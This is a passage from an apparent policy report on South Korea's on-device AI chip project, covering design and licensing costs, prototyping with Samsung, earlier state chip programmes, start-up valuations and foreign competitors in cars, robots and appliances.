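Mobilint will license much of the circuitry around the NPU. In November 2026 the Korean company Qualitas Semiconductor announced that it would supply Mobilint with links between chiplets, PCIe links to other electronics, and circuits for cameras and displays (전, 2026, *퀄리타스반도체, 모빌린트에 초고속 IP 통합 솔루션 공급…NPU 기반 AI SoC 협력*). The article doesn't mention Daedong, but the list overlaps with SEMIFIVE's description of the robot chip, so these circuits are probably for that chip.

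Qualitas supplies each link as a matched pair of an analogue circuit, which sends and receives signals, and a controller, which organises the data. If a link fails and its two halves come from different companies, engineers first have to work out which half is at fault. Many fast links on one advanced chip can also distort one another's signals, but moving them apart makes the chip larger. 전 reports that Mobilint and Qualitas focused their technical checks on this trade-off.

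Verification means finding the logical errors in the design before anyone manufactures it, and it often takes longer than writing the design. Software can simulate a whole SoC at perhaps 1,000 clock cycles a second, while the real chip runs at about a billion. Simulating one second of the chip's operation therefore takes

1,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 1 million seconds, or 11.6 days.

Machines called emulators are about a thousand times faster and take 17 minutes, but they are expensive. No team can test every situation. In a 2024 survey by Wilson Research Group and Siemens, which sells verification tools, only 14% of chip projects needed no corrected version. At that rate, about one of the project's eight chips would be right the first time.

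### From layout to farm machine

During layout, SEMIFIVE decides where billions of transistors and their wires go. At 1 gigahertz, a signal has one nanosecond to get from one storage circuit to the next. If a path takes 1.05 nanoseconds, the chip has to run more slowly or it will produce errors. Moving a block to shorten one path lengthens another, so engineers revise the layout many times.

Samsung provides scripts that reduce the number of repetitions, but a shortage of engineers may be the bigger obstacle. 전 reports that Samsung's design-house partners have been winning large development orders. One of them, Gaonchips, is on two of the project's teams.

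Tape-out is the release of the finished layout to the foundry, which uses it to make masks, the patterned plates for printing each layer of the chip. An advanced chip can need about 80 printing steps. At 1.2 days each, 80 steps take 96 days, and packaging adds at least another month. Most design changes after tape-out require new masks.

When the prototypes arrive, Mobilint has to check that they start, that the memory link reaches full speed and that power use stays within the limit. A link may work on a cool laboratory bench but fail inside a hot, sealed case. Software can work around some faults, for example by lowering the speed, but others need a corrected chip. The timetable above has room for one correction, and a second would leave Daedong without a season to test the corrected chip before the project ends.

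Mobilint then mounts the chip on a module and prepares the software that translates Daedong's AI models into instructions for the NPU. Trouble often starts with an unusual operation that the NPU can't do, which the slower main processor must then handle. Suppose the NPU is 50 times as fast as the processor but can do only 95% of a model's work. The overall speed-up is

1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 ÷ 50) ≈ 14.

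The missing 5% costs the chip more than two-thirds of its advantage.

Daedong then fits the module to its machines and tests them in the fields. Hyundai's trials will take longer because of the car industry's safety and reliability tests.

In mass production, the usual problem is yield, the share of chips that work. If the process leaves an average of 0.5 fatal defects per square centimetre, scattered at random, a chip of 0.8 square centimetres has a 67% chance (e^(−0.4)) of having none. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, the yield rises to 85%. The foundry improves the process over time, but an early customer pays for many of the failed chips.

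### What design IP and software cost

Licences for design IP are the largest part of development costs for fabless companies, according to Herald Business. Suppliers rarely publish prices, but ZDNet Korea reported that the design house CoAsia SEMI agreed in September 2026 to pay Qualitas about 2 billion won to license camera and display circuits. CoAsia SEMI had joined LG's home programme to develop two SoCs, so the licence may well be for those.

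Two billion won is about 7% of the state money available for an appliance chip and more than 40% of the average 2024 sales of South Korea's seven leading chip start-ups. An SoC needs many other licensed blocks, and many suppliers also charge a royalty on each chip sold.

A large company can spread the cost of a licence over several products and negotiate a better price, while a start-up typically has one or two designs and must pay years before it sells a chip. Design software creates a similar problem because suppliers usually charge for a period of time and for the number of copies running at once. Each month of delay therefore adds to the cost, which peaks just before tape-out, when engineers run hundreds of checks in parallel.

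The most widely quoted estimates of the cost of a complete chip design come from the American consultancy International Business Strategies. It put a 5-nanometre design at about $542 million and, in a later edition, $416 million. It estimates that a 2-nanometre design costs about $725 million, or 1.1 trillion won at the June 2026 exchange rate, which is more than the project's budget for all ten outputs.

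These figures are a poor guide to what a Korean start-up will spend, because they are for very large chips and include a great deal of software and verification, which is mostly engineers' pay. SEMIFIVE's order from March 2026 for a 4-nanometre NPU was worth only about 18 billion won, though that covers just the design house's part. The ratio between the estimates is more useful, with a 2-nanometre design costing between a third and three-quarters more than a 5-nanometre one. Hyundai's team would face an increase of roughly that size if it accepted Samsung's proposal to move the car chip to 2 nanometres. The project's average of 80 billion won per output looks tight for that chip even at 5 nanometres.

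### Help with the fees

On 15 June 2026 the ministry launched a support group, the Semiconductor Manufacturing Support Task Force. Herald Business counts 11 organisations that signed its memorandum, among them the ministry and KEIT, the state agency that manages its research projects. Asia Business Daily names these companies as members:

- Arm, which licenses processor cores
- Synopsys and Cadence, which sell design software and design IP
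- OpenEdges, a Korean specialist in memory connections
- Qualitas, which makes fast links
- Chips&Media, a Korean supplier of video circuits
- Samsung, as the foundry

The group was to work out how to cover the project's IP purchases and software fees, and how to secure production lines for prototypes. It had not published any rates or budget when it launched. If the money comes out of the project's 800 billion won, it will help companies pay these costs but won't increase the total they can spend.

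A subsidy for licences also ultimately goes to the suppliers, the largest of which are foreign. South Korea's own IP industry was starting to gain from the project too by October 2026, according to a Design & Reuse headline.

At the November meeting, IP companies also offered flexible payment and packages of IP that several fabless companies could share. Neither 장 nor 박 gives any terms. Flexible payment could mean instalments, or a fee due only when the chip enters production. For a company that borrows at 8%, paying 2 billion won three years later saves about 400 million won in today's money. It matters more whether the company would still owe the fee if the chip failed.

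The analogue part of a memory or camera link works only on the process it was designed for, so a shared 5-nanometre package is no use to a team working at 14 nanometres. Controllers and processor cores are easier to transfer. Shared packages will save the most if several of the eight chips use the same process.

### Sharing a wafer

A foundry needs a full set of masks to make even one chip. In a shared prototype run, it puts designs from several companies on the same masks and wafer, and the companies split the cost. A mask can print at most about 858 square millimetres at once. A chip of 86 square millimetres takes up a tenth of that area, so if the masks cost $15 million, its share is about $1.5 million.

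In a shared run, each company gets only a limited number of chips and must meet a fixed deadline or wait for the next run. A chip needs its own masks for mass production, but the shared run postpones that expense until the designers know whether the chip works.

In June 2026 Samsung planned 18 shared prototype runs for 2027, including the first it had announced for its 2-nanometre process, according to *삼성전자 파운드리, 국산 AI칩 지원사격…내년 2나노 MPW 확대* (권, 2026). By November the number had risen to 21, which 박 breaks down by process. The last column is based on the assumption that Samsung spaces the runs evenly.

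| Process | Runs in 2027 | Wait after missing one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 nm | 3 | 4 months |
| 4 nm | 4 | 3 months |
| 5 nm | 3 | 4 months |
| 8 nm | 3 | 4 months |
| 14 nm | 3 | 4 months |
| 28 nm | 5 | 2.4 months |

The number of 2- and 4-nanometre runs is the same as in June, so the three added runs use older processes. They may be runs for a single company, since the November total includes such runs.

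Design & Reuse's *South Korea to Invest approximately $600 Million* describes the 21 as requests that will get priority. The project is very unlikely to need that many prototypes in 2027, when most of its eight chips will still be in design. The 21 almost certainly make up Samsung's general calendar, which is also open to other customers, with preference for the project's teams.

Samsung plans to ask about the teams' needs in advance, fit them around its existing production schedule and give the teams priority, 장 reports. The reports mention no guaranteed number of places, no discount and no penalty if a prototype is late.

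The November plan also stops at 2027, which is too early for much of the project. A team that wants a prototype by the end of 2028 will typically need a place on a run in the first half of that year. Next year's runs will mainly help the appliance chip that the ministry has brought forward and teams that want to test one part of a design, such as an NPU core or a memory link, before building the rest.

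### Depending on Samsung

Samsung is the only foundry with a published role in the project. Using one foundry makes shared IP more practical and lets the ministry settle production problems with a single company. But a team that wanted to switch foundries would have to redo its layout and buy new versions of many IP blocks, which could easily take a year.

Samsung has good reason to treat the teams well, because it is far behind TSMC and needs customers, but it is now finding bigger ones. Besides Tesla, it has won an order for Nvidia's self-driving chips, according to an iNews24 headline. Hyundai's chip could compete with Nvidia's for production capacity as well as for use in cars, and priority for prototypes would not help it secure that capacity. The drone chip has slightly more support, because Samsung intends to work with KAI on mass production as well as development.

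LG has another reason to be cautious, because Samsung is its main rival in appliances. Foundries keep customers' designs confidential, but Samsung's foundry would still learn from LG's orders how many chips LG wanted and when.

Other foundries are available. FuriosaAI uses TSMC, and LG offers design services for TSMC's processes. In November 2026 Intel formed an AI alliance with 23 Korean companies, according to a Design & Reuse headline. A team should decide whether to keep these options open before it licenses its IP.

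### The two design blocks

The project's other two outputs are blocks of design IP, one for an advanced manufacturing process and one for extreme environments. 장 does not specify their exact function or their developers.

A link to LPDDR6 memory or between chiplets would be a sensible choice for the advanced block, because several of the eight chips could use it and the usual suppliers are foreign. Qualitas is a plausible developer because it agreed in April 2026 to supply 2-nanometre IP to an American AI chip company, according to a headline from 전's outlet.

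Chip designers want IP that has already worked in silicon, so a developer of new IP first has to make a test chip on one of Samsung's prototype runs. The project's own teams will choose their IP in 2027, so a block that arrives in 2030 would be too late for them and could help only the next generation of chips.

The block for extreme environments has to cope with conditions such as heat, cold or radiation. One established method against radiation is to build a circuit three times and let the copies vote. If each copy has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong at a given moment, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is about

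3 × 0.001² = 3 in a million.

This makes errors over 300 times rarer but more than triples the circuit's area. KAI's drone chip is the obvious first use, and Daedong might want the protection against heat. The market is small, so a private IP company would have little reason to develop such a block without state money.

### Who supervises the work

The buyer companies lead the tasks, set the specifications and provide the test sites. The ministry calls them "innovative buyers", as opposed to buyers that wait for a finished product.

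A strategy committee of officials and outside experts oversees all the tasks. Its co-chairs are the vice minister of industry and Kim Jin-sang, president of Kyung Hee University in Seoul. At the start of each year it is to review and approve that year's development plans, check progress, and settle technical problems and conflicts between companies.

The committee will probably have many issues to settle. For example, two teams may want the same place on a 2-nanometre run, or Mobilint may have too few engineers for its four tasks. But a yearly review is slow for chip development, because a team that changed its specification in February could work on the new version for ten months before the next review, unless the committee stepped in earlier.

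Korean research law allows ministries to change or stop a state-funded project after a special evaluation, but it is unclear from accounts of the roadmap when the committee would ask for one. Stopping work on a weak chip would free money for the others, but it would also leave the ministry with fewer than ten chips, which gives the vice minister a reason to continue.

### Does anyone have to buy the chips?

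No published rule requires a buyer company to purchase the finished chip. The last duty that 장 and 박 list is testing the chip in a product. Lee Min-woo, the ministry official in charge of industrial growth, said that real cooperation is proved when companies adopt the technology in their products, but he announced no penalty for those that don't.

The companies may have private agreements. LX Semicon's expected role in managing mass production suggests that Hyundai at least intends to order. Buyers also help pay for development, which discourages companies with no interest in the chips from joining. By 2030, though, they will have spent that money whether or not they order, and a sensible purchasing manager will compare the Korean chip with the alternatives.

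A firm obligation to buy the chips would be hard to write. LG can't know in 2026 what a home hub will need in 2030, and using an outdated chip would make its products worse. The ministry could instead ask each buyer to commit to a modest first order at an agreed price if the chip passes agreed tests. A start-up could show that commitment to a bank or an investor. Without the commitment, the buyer writes the specification and runs the trial but can still choose a foreign chip even if the Korean one passes.

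## What other Korean state programmes for AI chips have delivered

South Korea started the Next-Generation Intelligent Semiconductor programme, an AI chip programme of similar size, in September 2020, and it is still running. Its budget for 2020 to 2029 is 1.0096 trillion won. It began with 82 tasks for 103 companies, 32 universities and 12 research institutes, according to Moon's *Launch of AI Semiconductor Public-Private Dream Team*. At the launch, buyers, chip designers and foundries signed a memorandum promising to share performance requirements early and to manufacture designs for testing. The on-device project's memorandum of September 2025 had much the same terms.

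The argument for funding these programmes has changed little. In January 2020 Choi Ki-young, then science minister, called AI chips "an early-stage industry without an overwhelming leader", as Kim reported in *Promotion of Next-Generation Intelligent Semiconductor Technology Development Project*. Five years later, Ahn Deok-geun said almost the same of physical AI. Nvidia already led in data centres when Choi spoke, and its lead is now much larger.

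### A trillion won in small pieces

The industry and science ministries split the programme roughly in half. The industry ministry's 45 projects were to receive 521.6 billion won over seven years, 427.7 billion of it from the state. Moon, in *Ministry of Industry Launches 45 Projects with 91 Companies*, gives this breakdown:

| Field | Projects | Funding in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips for future vehicles | 10 | 9.3 billion won |
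| AI chips for connected appliances | 8 | 9.2 billion won |
| Chips for robots | 2 | 2.0 billion won |
| Medical chips | 4 | 3.4 billion won |
| Chips for energy and other public uses | 3 | 3.3 billion won |
| Manufacturing technology | 18 | 17.4 billion won |

Twenty of the 45 projects were for cars, appliances and robots, which are also the main markets of the on-device project. They averaged only 11.6 billion won each, enough for research, a circuit block or a simple chip, but hardly enough for a modern driving SoC. The on-device project has about 80 billion won per output, seven times as much, so the ministry seems to have learned that it had divided its money among too many projects.

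The science ministry had the other 488 billion won. It set aside 247.5 billion for chip design, with the goal of at least ten commercial NPUs, ETNews reported. SK Telecom, the country's largest mobile operator, led a 70.8 billion won project on server chips that included FuriosaAI and DeepX. Telechips led a 46 billion won project on NPUs for its automotive chips. Nextchip led a third project, worth about 42 billion won, for security cameras and biometric devices, which also included DeepX.

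### Which chips reached customers

The server chips have progressed the most. SK Telecom's team aimed to build a server module capable of 2 petaflops, or 2,000 trillion operations a second. Korean companies exhibited NPUs of that class in December 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *First Public Release of Domestic NPU Performance Indicator*.

Some server chips are also in daily use. SK Telecom runs its phone-call summaries on Rebellions' ATOM chips, which handle up to 50 million requests a day. LG AI Research runs its EXAONE language models on FuriosaAI's Renegade. The science ministry says both chips came from state-funded research, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Inspects Commercialization of Domestic AI Semiconductors*.

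Rebellions wasn't in any of the science ministry's original chip-design teams, but it ended up with the chip business of SK Telecom, which was in the biggest team. SK Telecom had put its own AI chips into a subsidiary, Sapeon, which later agreed to merge with Rebellions, as The Asia Business Daily's *Korean Companies Valued Over 1 Trillion Won Shine Among Global AI Powerhouses* recounts.

Among chips for devices, DeepX's DX-M1 and Mobilint's chips are on sale. That makes at least four product lines with customers, against a goal of ten commercial chips by 2029. Neither ministry appears to have published a full count or a sales total.

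The record in cars looks weaker. The industry ministry's ten vehicle projects aimed, among other things, to develop an NPU for driver assistance. Six years later, Hyundai was still struggling to find a suitable designer for its driver-assistance chip. The earlier projects may have trained engineers or produced useful circuit blocks, but they didn't give Hyundai an obvious supplier.

They also took a long time. According to Digital Today, the science ministry dates the commercial stage of Korean AI chips to 2026, six years after the programme began. The on-device teams have four and a half years. They start with working NPUs, which FuriosaAI and DeepX did not have in 2020, but most are designing for customers whose requirements are harder to meet than a data centre's.

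### The appliance chip from Gwangju

A much smaller programme aimed to develop an AI chip for home appliances, as LG's team is doing now. In 2021 the industry ministry's research agency picked a group in Gwangju, a city with many appliance factories, to develop an AI SoC by 2024. Park reported a budget of 7.7 billion won, with 4.5 billion from the national government, 1 billion from local government and 2.2 billion from companies. Local manufacturers had said in a survey that they wanted AI products but found chip development too difficult. A fabless company with experience in image processing was to design the chip, and the manufacturers were to test it.

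It isn't clear whether the chip ever went into a product. The group's largest appliance maker, Winia Dimchae, would have been the natural first customer. But it filed for court receivership in October 2023, more than a year before the programme was due to end, so it was unlikely to launch an appliance with a new chip.

LG is a far stronger buyer, and each of its three chips has a budget of about 30 billion won, almost four times the Gwangju budget. But the Gwangju group, like several teams in the on-device project, had one main buyer. In that position, a technically sound chip can still lose its market because of trouble at another company.

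### K-Cloud and its reviewers

K-Cloud was meant to put Korean chips into the country's data centres. According to Oh, in *Ministry of Science and ICT Accelerates 'K-Cloud' with 100 Billion Won Investment*, it began with trials in 2023, for which the science ministry announced 100 billion won and seven projects. The ministry then proposed a 940.5 billion won research programme. Its goals included data centres that use a tenth of the energy of GPU-based ones and train AI models at least twice as efficiently. The ministry also wanted Korean technology to have more than 20% of the domestic market.

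Reviewers passed the programme in June 2024, but with only 403.1 billion won for 2025 to 2030. The details of their reasoning became public in March 2025. The Asia Business Daily's *Replacing GPUs Is Not Easy* describes four objections from KISTEP, the state institute that carried out the review:

- The ministry had no plan for obtaining chips that could train AI models. KISTEP found little evidence that Rebellions' or FuriosaAI's chips were good enough for training.
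- The ministry had pushed ahead without properly checking how well Korean NPUs performed.
- Processing-in-memory chips, which do some of the arithmetic inside the memory, were still in testing at Samsung and SK hynix, so their supply was uncertain.
- Sixty-three companies had sent letters of intent, but none had committed a specific amount of money.

The first objection wouldn't apply to on-device chips. A refrigerator or a car runs a finished model, and its manufacturer can train that model on Nvidia's GPUs.

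Reviewers could reasonably have asked for tests on existing chips before approving the more ambitious ones, because HyperAccel has never supplied an NPU for a car and Mobilint has yet to show that its design can run a humanoid's large models. They would have had less reason to ask for tests before approving the entry-level appliance chip, since LG has sold similar products for years.

The on-device project has no direct equivalent of processing-in-memory, but some of its teams also depend on parts that are barely available. For example, the robot chip SEMIFIVE is developing needs LPDDR6 memory, which Hyundai may also want.

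The companies' planned contribution to K-Cloud fell from 141.1 billion won to 60.4 billion, which the newspaper links to the missing commitments. But it was 15% of the total both before and after the cut, so the reviewers seem to have reduced state and company funding in the same proportion. In the on-device project, companies are to pay 36% and the buyers lead the teams. That is a better sign of demand than 63 letters, provided the companies pay much of their share in cash.

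K-Cloud is only in its second year, so it is too early to judge it against its 2030 goals. It now supports data processing units, which take over the work of moving data around a server, and links that let processors share memory. The best result reported so far comes from the start-up MangoBoost. Its technology, combined with a GPU from the American company AMD, gave more performance for the money than Nvidia's H100, according to Digital Today (2026). The result is useful, but the H100 dates from 2022, and the system still relies on a foreign GPU, which the programme is meant to replace.

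The government's own purchases have favoured GPUs over Korean AI chips. In April 2025 the government planned to spend 1.46 trillion won on 10,000 advanced GPUs within the year, more than three times K-Cloud's whole budget. Under the same plan, *'국가 AI역량 강화방안' 후속조치* (2025), Korean chips would make up as much as 50% of a new national AI computing centre by 2030. Two tenders for the centre attracted no bidders, and the government dropped the Korean-chip requirement before the third. The industry ministry could face the same problem if it tried to force LG or Hyundai to buy the on-device chips.

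### Six teams with products to test

On 5 September 2025 the science ministry picked six teams to build products that run AI without the cloud. Each team pairs a company that wants the product with Korean developers of AI hardware and software, and gets a chance to show the product is commercially viable, according to MLex's *South Korea picks teams to develop, test on-device AI gadgets* (2025).

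This programme sounds much like the industry ministry's project, and the two overlap. Both seek the same kinds of buyers and draw on the same small group of chip designers, whose engineers can't work for both at once. But the science ministry's six teams are building products, while the industry ministry is paying for new chips that won't exist until about 2028. The six teams are therefore almost certainly using chips that are already available.

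The schemes could benefit from each other if the ministries shared the results. A trial in 2026 might show that a chip overheats in a sealed case or that its software can't convert a common AI model. Mobilint or HyperAccel could then fix the problem in the next design instead of discovering it in a prototype. It would have been better still to finish the trials before the new teams wrote their specifications.

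The science ministry began field trials fairly late. In May 2025 it added 49.4 billion won to its AI chip budget after critics complained that support ended once a chip was developed, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government Injects 49.4 Billion KRW Supplementary Budget*. Other trials now include a poultry-farm robot using Mobilint's technology and an unmanned sea-surveillance boat using FuriosaAI's.

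According to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT to Create Success Stories*, the ministry also pays for two-year trials abroad because foreign customers often want to see a chip in use before they order it. At least two trials have led to export contracts, one for a wheelchair platform tested in the West Midlands in England and the other for a water-monitoring system developed with an energy company in the United Arab Emirates.

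K-Perf, another of the ministry's efforts, may prove more useful to the on-device project. It is a set of performance tests that 15 chip suppliers and customers announced in December 2025. The tests measure chips with models and workloads that customers use, and Renegade and Rebellions' Rebel-100 have both passed. The government plans to extend K-Perf to on-device chips, Digital Today reported. LG or Daedong could then compare a Korean chip with a foreign one on the same job, without relying on advertised TOPS. The Asia Business Daily's *Only a Physical AI Semiconductor Promotion Center Will Make K-NPUs Sell* reports that DeepX's chief executive, Kim Nokwon, has asked for something similar for public buyers, who he says need to evaluate chips fully before they buy.

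### Large valuations, small sales

Rebellions, FuriosaAI and DeepX are the best-known companies to have taken part in these programmes. Investors value them at about 3 trillion won each, though their sales are very small. The sales and valuations below, and the funding of Rebellions and DeepX, come from 전자신문's *AI 반도체 유니콘… 상장 속도 늦춘다* (2026).

| Company | Sales in 2025 | Valuation in July 2026 | Valuation ÷ sales | Latest funding round |
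|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebellions | 32 billion won | about 3 trillion won | 94 | 640 billion won, closed in March 2026 |
| FuriosaAI | 5.7 billion won | 3.4 trillion won | 596 | 820 billion won, closed in November 2026 |
| DeepX | 3.3 billion won | about 2.85 trillion won | 864 | 300–350 billion won, still open in July 2026 |

All three companies have put off going public until they have stronger results. Rebellions aims to list in the first half of 2027 and FuriosaAI in the second half of 2028. DeepX wants to increase its sales and break even before it considers a listing.

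FuriosaAI's sales should be much higher in 2026. The company expects to produce 20,000 Renegade chips this year and more than 40,000 in 2027, according to its announcement on Design & Reuse, *FuriosaAI Secures $620 Million Series D*. Samsung SDS, Samsung's IT services company, rents out computing time on the chips. The Korea Times reported that FuriosaAI will also supply 1,800 chips to a data centre in Sweden and plans to deliver more than 8,800 there in total. The first batch is 9% of this year's expected production.

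Exports are still small. By June 2026, Korean AI chip companies together had signed export contracts worth a little over $30 million, or 46.1 billion won. That is less than 0.02% of South Korea's chip exports in 2025. DeepX sells the kind of chip the on-device project is about, and its partnership with the Chinese internet company Baidu gives it a way into the Chinese market. Its 2025 sales are a poor measure of demand because mass production only began that August.

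### How much of this the state can take credit for

In June 2026, IITP, the agency that manages the science ministry's technology research, named the growth of Korean AI chip companies as the country's top achievement in information technology research. It pointed to more than 470 billion won of state research money since 2020, as Nam (2026) reports in *IITP recognizes domestic AI chip ecosystem growth as Korea's top R&D achievement*. IITP was judging its own work, and its main evidence was how much money FuriosaAI and Rebellions had raised.

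Much of that money comes from the state too. The largest investor in FuriosaAI's latest round was the National Growth Fund, a state-backed fund of about $99.6 billion for strategic industries, which put in $280 million. The state-owned Korea Development Bank added $22 million. Together they supplied

(280 + 22) ÷ 620 = 49%

of the round, before counting the state's Export-Import Bank, which also invested. Foreign investors contributed $110 million, or 18%. The National Growth Fund also took part in Rebellions' March round, according to Shin (2026), in *Growing AI Semiconductors and Expanding into Physical AI*. A high valuation is therefore weak evidence that state research worked, when another part of the state is helping to set the price.

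Private investment in Korean AI chip start-ups also began before the big programmes. The venture capital firm DSC Investment first backed FuriosaAI in 2017, three years before the Next-Generation programme, and the internet company Naver invested at about the same stage. The worldwide AI boom then raised the value of almost every company with a plausible alternative to Nvidia. Some of these start-ups would probably have survived without research grants.

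The state's help may have mattered most when the companies were very small. From 2020 the start-ups ministry and Arm let young companies develop their first prototypes without paying for Arm's design IP. Over four years the scheme supported 48 companies with 4 billion won, including FuriosaAI, DeepX and Rebellions. This account comes from the former minister who set up the scheme, in The Asia Business Daily's *The Future of Korean AI Semiconductors Shown by FuriosaAI*, and she understandably cites the companies that succeeded. Still, the scheme cost half a percent of the on-device project's budget and dealt with a real obstacle for companies with no sales. The industry ministry could copy it cheaply for companies outside its chosen teams.

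Large Korean customers were at least as important as grants. SK Telecom and KT, two of Rebellions' main customers, also own shares in it, so they had an extra reason to put up with the problems of a new chip. Buyers in the on-device project share development costs, but this ties them to a start-up less closely than owning shares that lose value if it fails.

### Beside the 1,350 trillion won plan

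On 29 June 2026, two weeks after the bidders' information session for the on-device project, President Lee Jae-myung announced investments of 1,350 trillion won over about ten years. Samsung and SK hynix are to spend 800 trillion won, 1,000 times the cost of the on-device project, on four memory factories. SK, Naver and the energy and retail group GS are to spend the other 550 trillion on AI data centres, according to The Next Web's *South Korea bets $880bn to win the AI era* (2026).

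The comparison makes the project look smaller than it is, because factories cost far more than designs and nearly all of the 1,350 trillion won is companies' own money. FuriosaAI's funding is a better comparison. The National Growth Fund's $280 million investment, about 370 billion won at the exchange rate of that round, equals 72% of what the state plans to spend on all ten on-device outputs. The fund could eventually recover its money by selling the shares, but the investment still suggests that data-centre chips have priority for public money.

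Most of the June plan would also make South Korea more dependent on memory. The government expects the new factories in the mid-2030s, so they won't ease the memory shortage for small chip designers soon.

Unlike the on-device project, the plan includes government purchases. The government plans to buy humanoid robots for schools, the armed forces and disaster response, to help raise South Korea's share of the world market from 1% to 20%. If it bought robots that use LG and Mobilint's chip, the chip would have a customer other than LG. But the government hasn't said that the robots must contain Korean chips, and LG's humanoid would have to be good enough to win the orders.

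## Whether Korean chips can compete with Nvidia, Qualcomm and Chinese makers

The industry ministry expects Korean chips to find buyers because it considers the market for on-device AI still open. No company dominates AI chips for devices the way Nvidia dominates AI servers. A device chip also has to work well with a particular product, which favours designers who work closely with the product's maker. The ministry believes South Korea can get ahead because it has promising fabless companies and world-class manufacturers, 장 reported in June 2026.

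Kim Byung-soo, who heads a chip research centre at the Korea Electronics Technology Institute, said in July 2026 that the lack of a dominant product gave Korean chip designers an opportunity, but warned that manufacturers won't adopt a chip just because it is good. He said its designer also has to tailor it to a specific need, optimise the software, test it in the field and get it into mass production (황, 2026, *한국전자기술연구원 "온디바이스 AI, 국내 팹리스 기업에 기회"*).

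Kim Yong-seok of Gachon University is more enthusiastic. He told 장 and 진 (2026), in *"韓 피지컬 AI, 첨단 제조업 위에 온디바이스 반도체 뿌리내려야"*, that the market is only starting and that the next five years will be very important. He called the project very well planned because each chip's designer and future user develop it together. Kim knows both sides of that relationship from his 31 years at Samsung, where he developed chips and later led a Galaxy software team. But he also chairs the M.AX Alliance's AI chip committee, according to *"대기업이 국산칩 써줘야"…삼성·Arm 뭉친 AI반도체 연합군* (권, 2026), so he is hardly a neutral judge of the project.

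Past changes in technology give some reason to think Korean chips could compete. Samsung and LG overtook Sony when digital television arrived, and the iPhone ended Nokia's lead in phones, according to an opinion column in 전자신문. However, Samsung and LG were already large television makers by then, while the designers in the chip project are mostly small. South Korea has only about 1% of the fabless business.

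A market without a dominant supplier can also be a market with many good ones, and that describes most of the project's markets.

### Cars

The leading driving chips differ enormously in advertised speed.

| Chip | Advertised TOPS | Carmakers using or ordering it |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Drive Thor | Up to 1,000 | Li Auto, Xiaomi |
| XPeng Turing | 750 | XPeng |
| Qualcomm Snapdragon 8797 | 640 | Leapmotor |
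| Horizon Robotics Journey 6P | 560 | Chery |
| Mobileye EyeQ6 High | 34 | Volkswagen group |

The figures are only roughly comparable, because companies count operations differently. Still, Mobileye's place at the bottom supports the ministry's view that fit matters. Mobileye, an Israeli company, sells around 30 million chips a year for about $50 each, and most are slower than the EyeQ6 High. It designs the chip and the driver-assistance software together, so it needs much less computing power. A Korean chip doesn't need 1,000 TOPS either, but it would have to compete with Mobileye on price.

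Low power use is a smaller advantage in a car than in other products. An electric car that uses 15 kilowatt-hours per 100 kilometres draws 9 kilowatts at 60 km/h. Saving 100 watts in the driving computer would extend its range by about 1%. It would also simplify cooling, but Hyundai is unlikely to choose a slower chip for those benefits alone.

Carmakers sometimes change suppliers. BMW used Mobileye's technology for years, then developed the driver-assistance system for its new iX3 with Qualcomm. XPeng used Nvidia chips before it designed its own. A newcomer can therefore win orders, usually when a carmaker is planning a new generation of cars.

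Horizon Robotics is the best precedent for the Korean project. It was founded in Beijing in 2015, got its first chip into a production car in 2020 and had shipped more than 10 million chips by August 2025. Its customers were Chinese carmakers, and Korean chip designers lack a customer base like that. Horizon could sell to dozens of brands in the world's largest car market, while LX Semicon and HyperAccel are designing for one group, Hyundai. If Hyundai cancels or delays a model, they have no other customer like BYD or Chery to sell to.

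### Robots and drones

The ministry's claim that nobody dominates in robots is doubtful, even by its own supporters' account. Kim Yong-seok told 장 and 진 that Nvidia is locking robot makers into its Jetson computers, Isaac simulation software and GR00T models for humanoids. He also said China controls much of the supply of robot parts and competes on price.

Nvidia has sold Jetson Thor, its computer for large robots, since August 2025. The table compares it with a smaller Jetson and with Mobilint's existing ARIES card. The last column again uses a language model with 1.5 gigabytes of parameters.

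| Computer | Power | Memory speed | Ceiling for the 1.5 GB model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Thor | 40–130 W | 273 GB/s | 182 tokens/s |
| Jetson Orin Nano Super | 7–25 W | 102 GB/s | 68 tokens/s |
| ARIES | 25 W | 66 GB/s | 44 tokens/s |

A humanoid could reason roughly four times as fast with Thor as with ARIES, but Thor can use five times the power. Thor is also expensive, with a launch price of $2,999 per module for orders of at least 1,000. A Korean chip could compete by being cheaper and using less power.

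The Orin Nano Super is a tougher competitor. It has faster memory than ARIES at the same maximum power and includes a main processor, which ARIES lacks. Its developer kit started at $249. ARIES is better suited to robots that process several camera feeds, because that work depends more on arithmetic. Mobilint's new robot chip will have faster memory, but it will arrive in 2028 at the earliest and compete with whatever Nvidia is selling by then.

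Nvidia has no Jetson below about 7 watts, and the market there is more open. Mobilint's REGULUS and DeepX's DX-M1 both fit this range, but they have plenty of competition. The Israeli company Hailo sells a 26 TOPS chip that typically uses 2.5 watts, and hobbyists can buy it on an add-on board for $110. China's Rockchip sells complete SoCs with small NPUs, which many robot makers already know how to use.

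Qualcomm is pursuing the same customers. In January 2026 it introduced a processor for humanoids and larger mobile robots and named the American humanoid maker Figure as a partner. John Deere was already evaluating Nvidia's Jetson Thor for farm machines when the computer went on sale. Daedong will therefore have to compete with a much larger tractor maker that can build on a finished computer.

A Korean chip is best protected from Chinese competition in military drones, because the armed forces have strong security reasons to avoid Chinese parts. Without such a chip, KAI would probably turn to Nvidia and Qualcomm, whose processors the American drone maker Skydio uses.

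### Appliances

Most washing machines and refrigerators have no NPU. A simple controller costing a dollar or two runs the motor, reads the sensors and responds to the buttons. LG's entry chip therefore competes mainly with the option of leaving AI out, and hardly at all with Nvidia.

Manufacturers have more chips to choose from for products that need vision. Many robot vacuum cleaners use inexpensive SoCs from the Chinese companies Rockchip or Allwinner. Samsung designs its own chips but chose a Qualcomm processor for the high-end robot vacuum it showed in January 2026. LG can use its own DQ-C for simpler tasks, but its premium chip will have to match foreign SoCs already sold for several kinds of product.

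The ministry's argument about fit is strongest for home appliances. LG knows which sensors, motors and voice functions its appliances will have, and can leave out everything else. A standard chip from Qualcomm may include phone or camera circuits that LG would pay for but not use. The argument is weaker for humanoids, because nobody yet knows which AI models will work best in them in 2030. A chip closely fitted to one model may not suit the one that works best, so spare computing power is useful.

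Small Korean manufacturers are already trying local chips. At a Seoul trade fair in October 2026, three of them showed products with Korean NPUs, according to 진 (2026), in *'K-반도체' 품은 온디바이스 AI 한자리에*:

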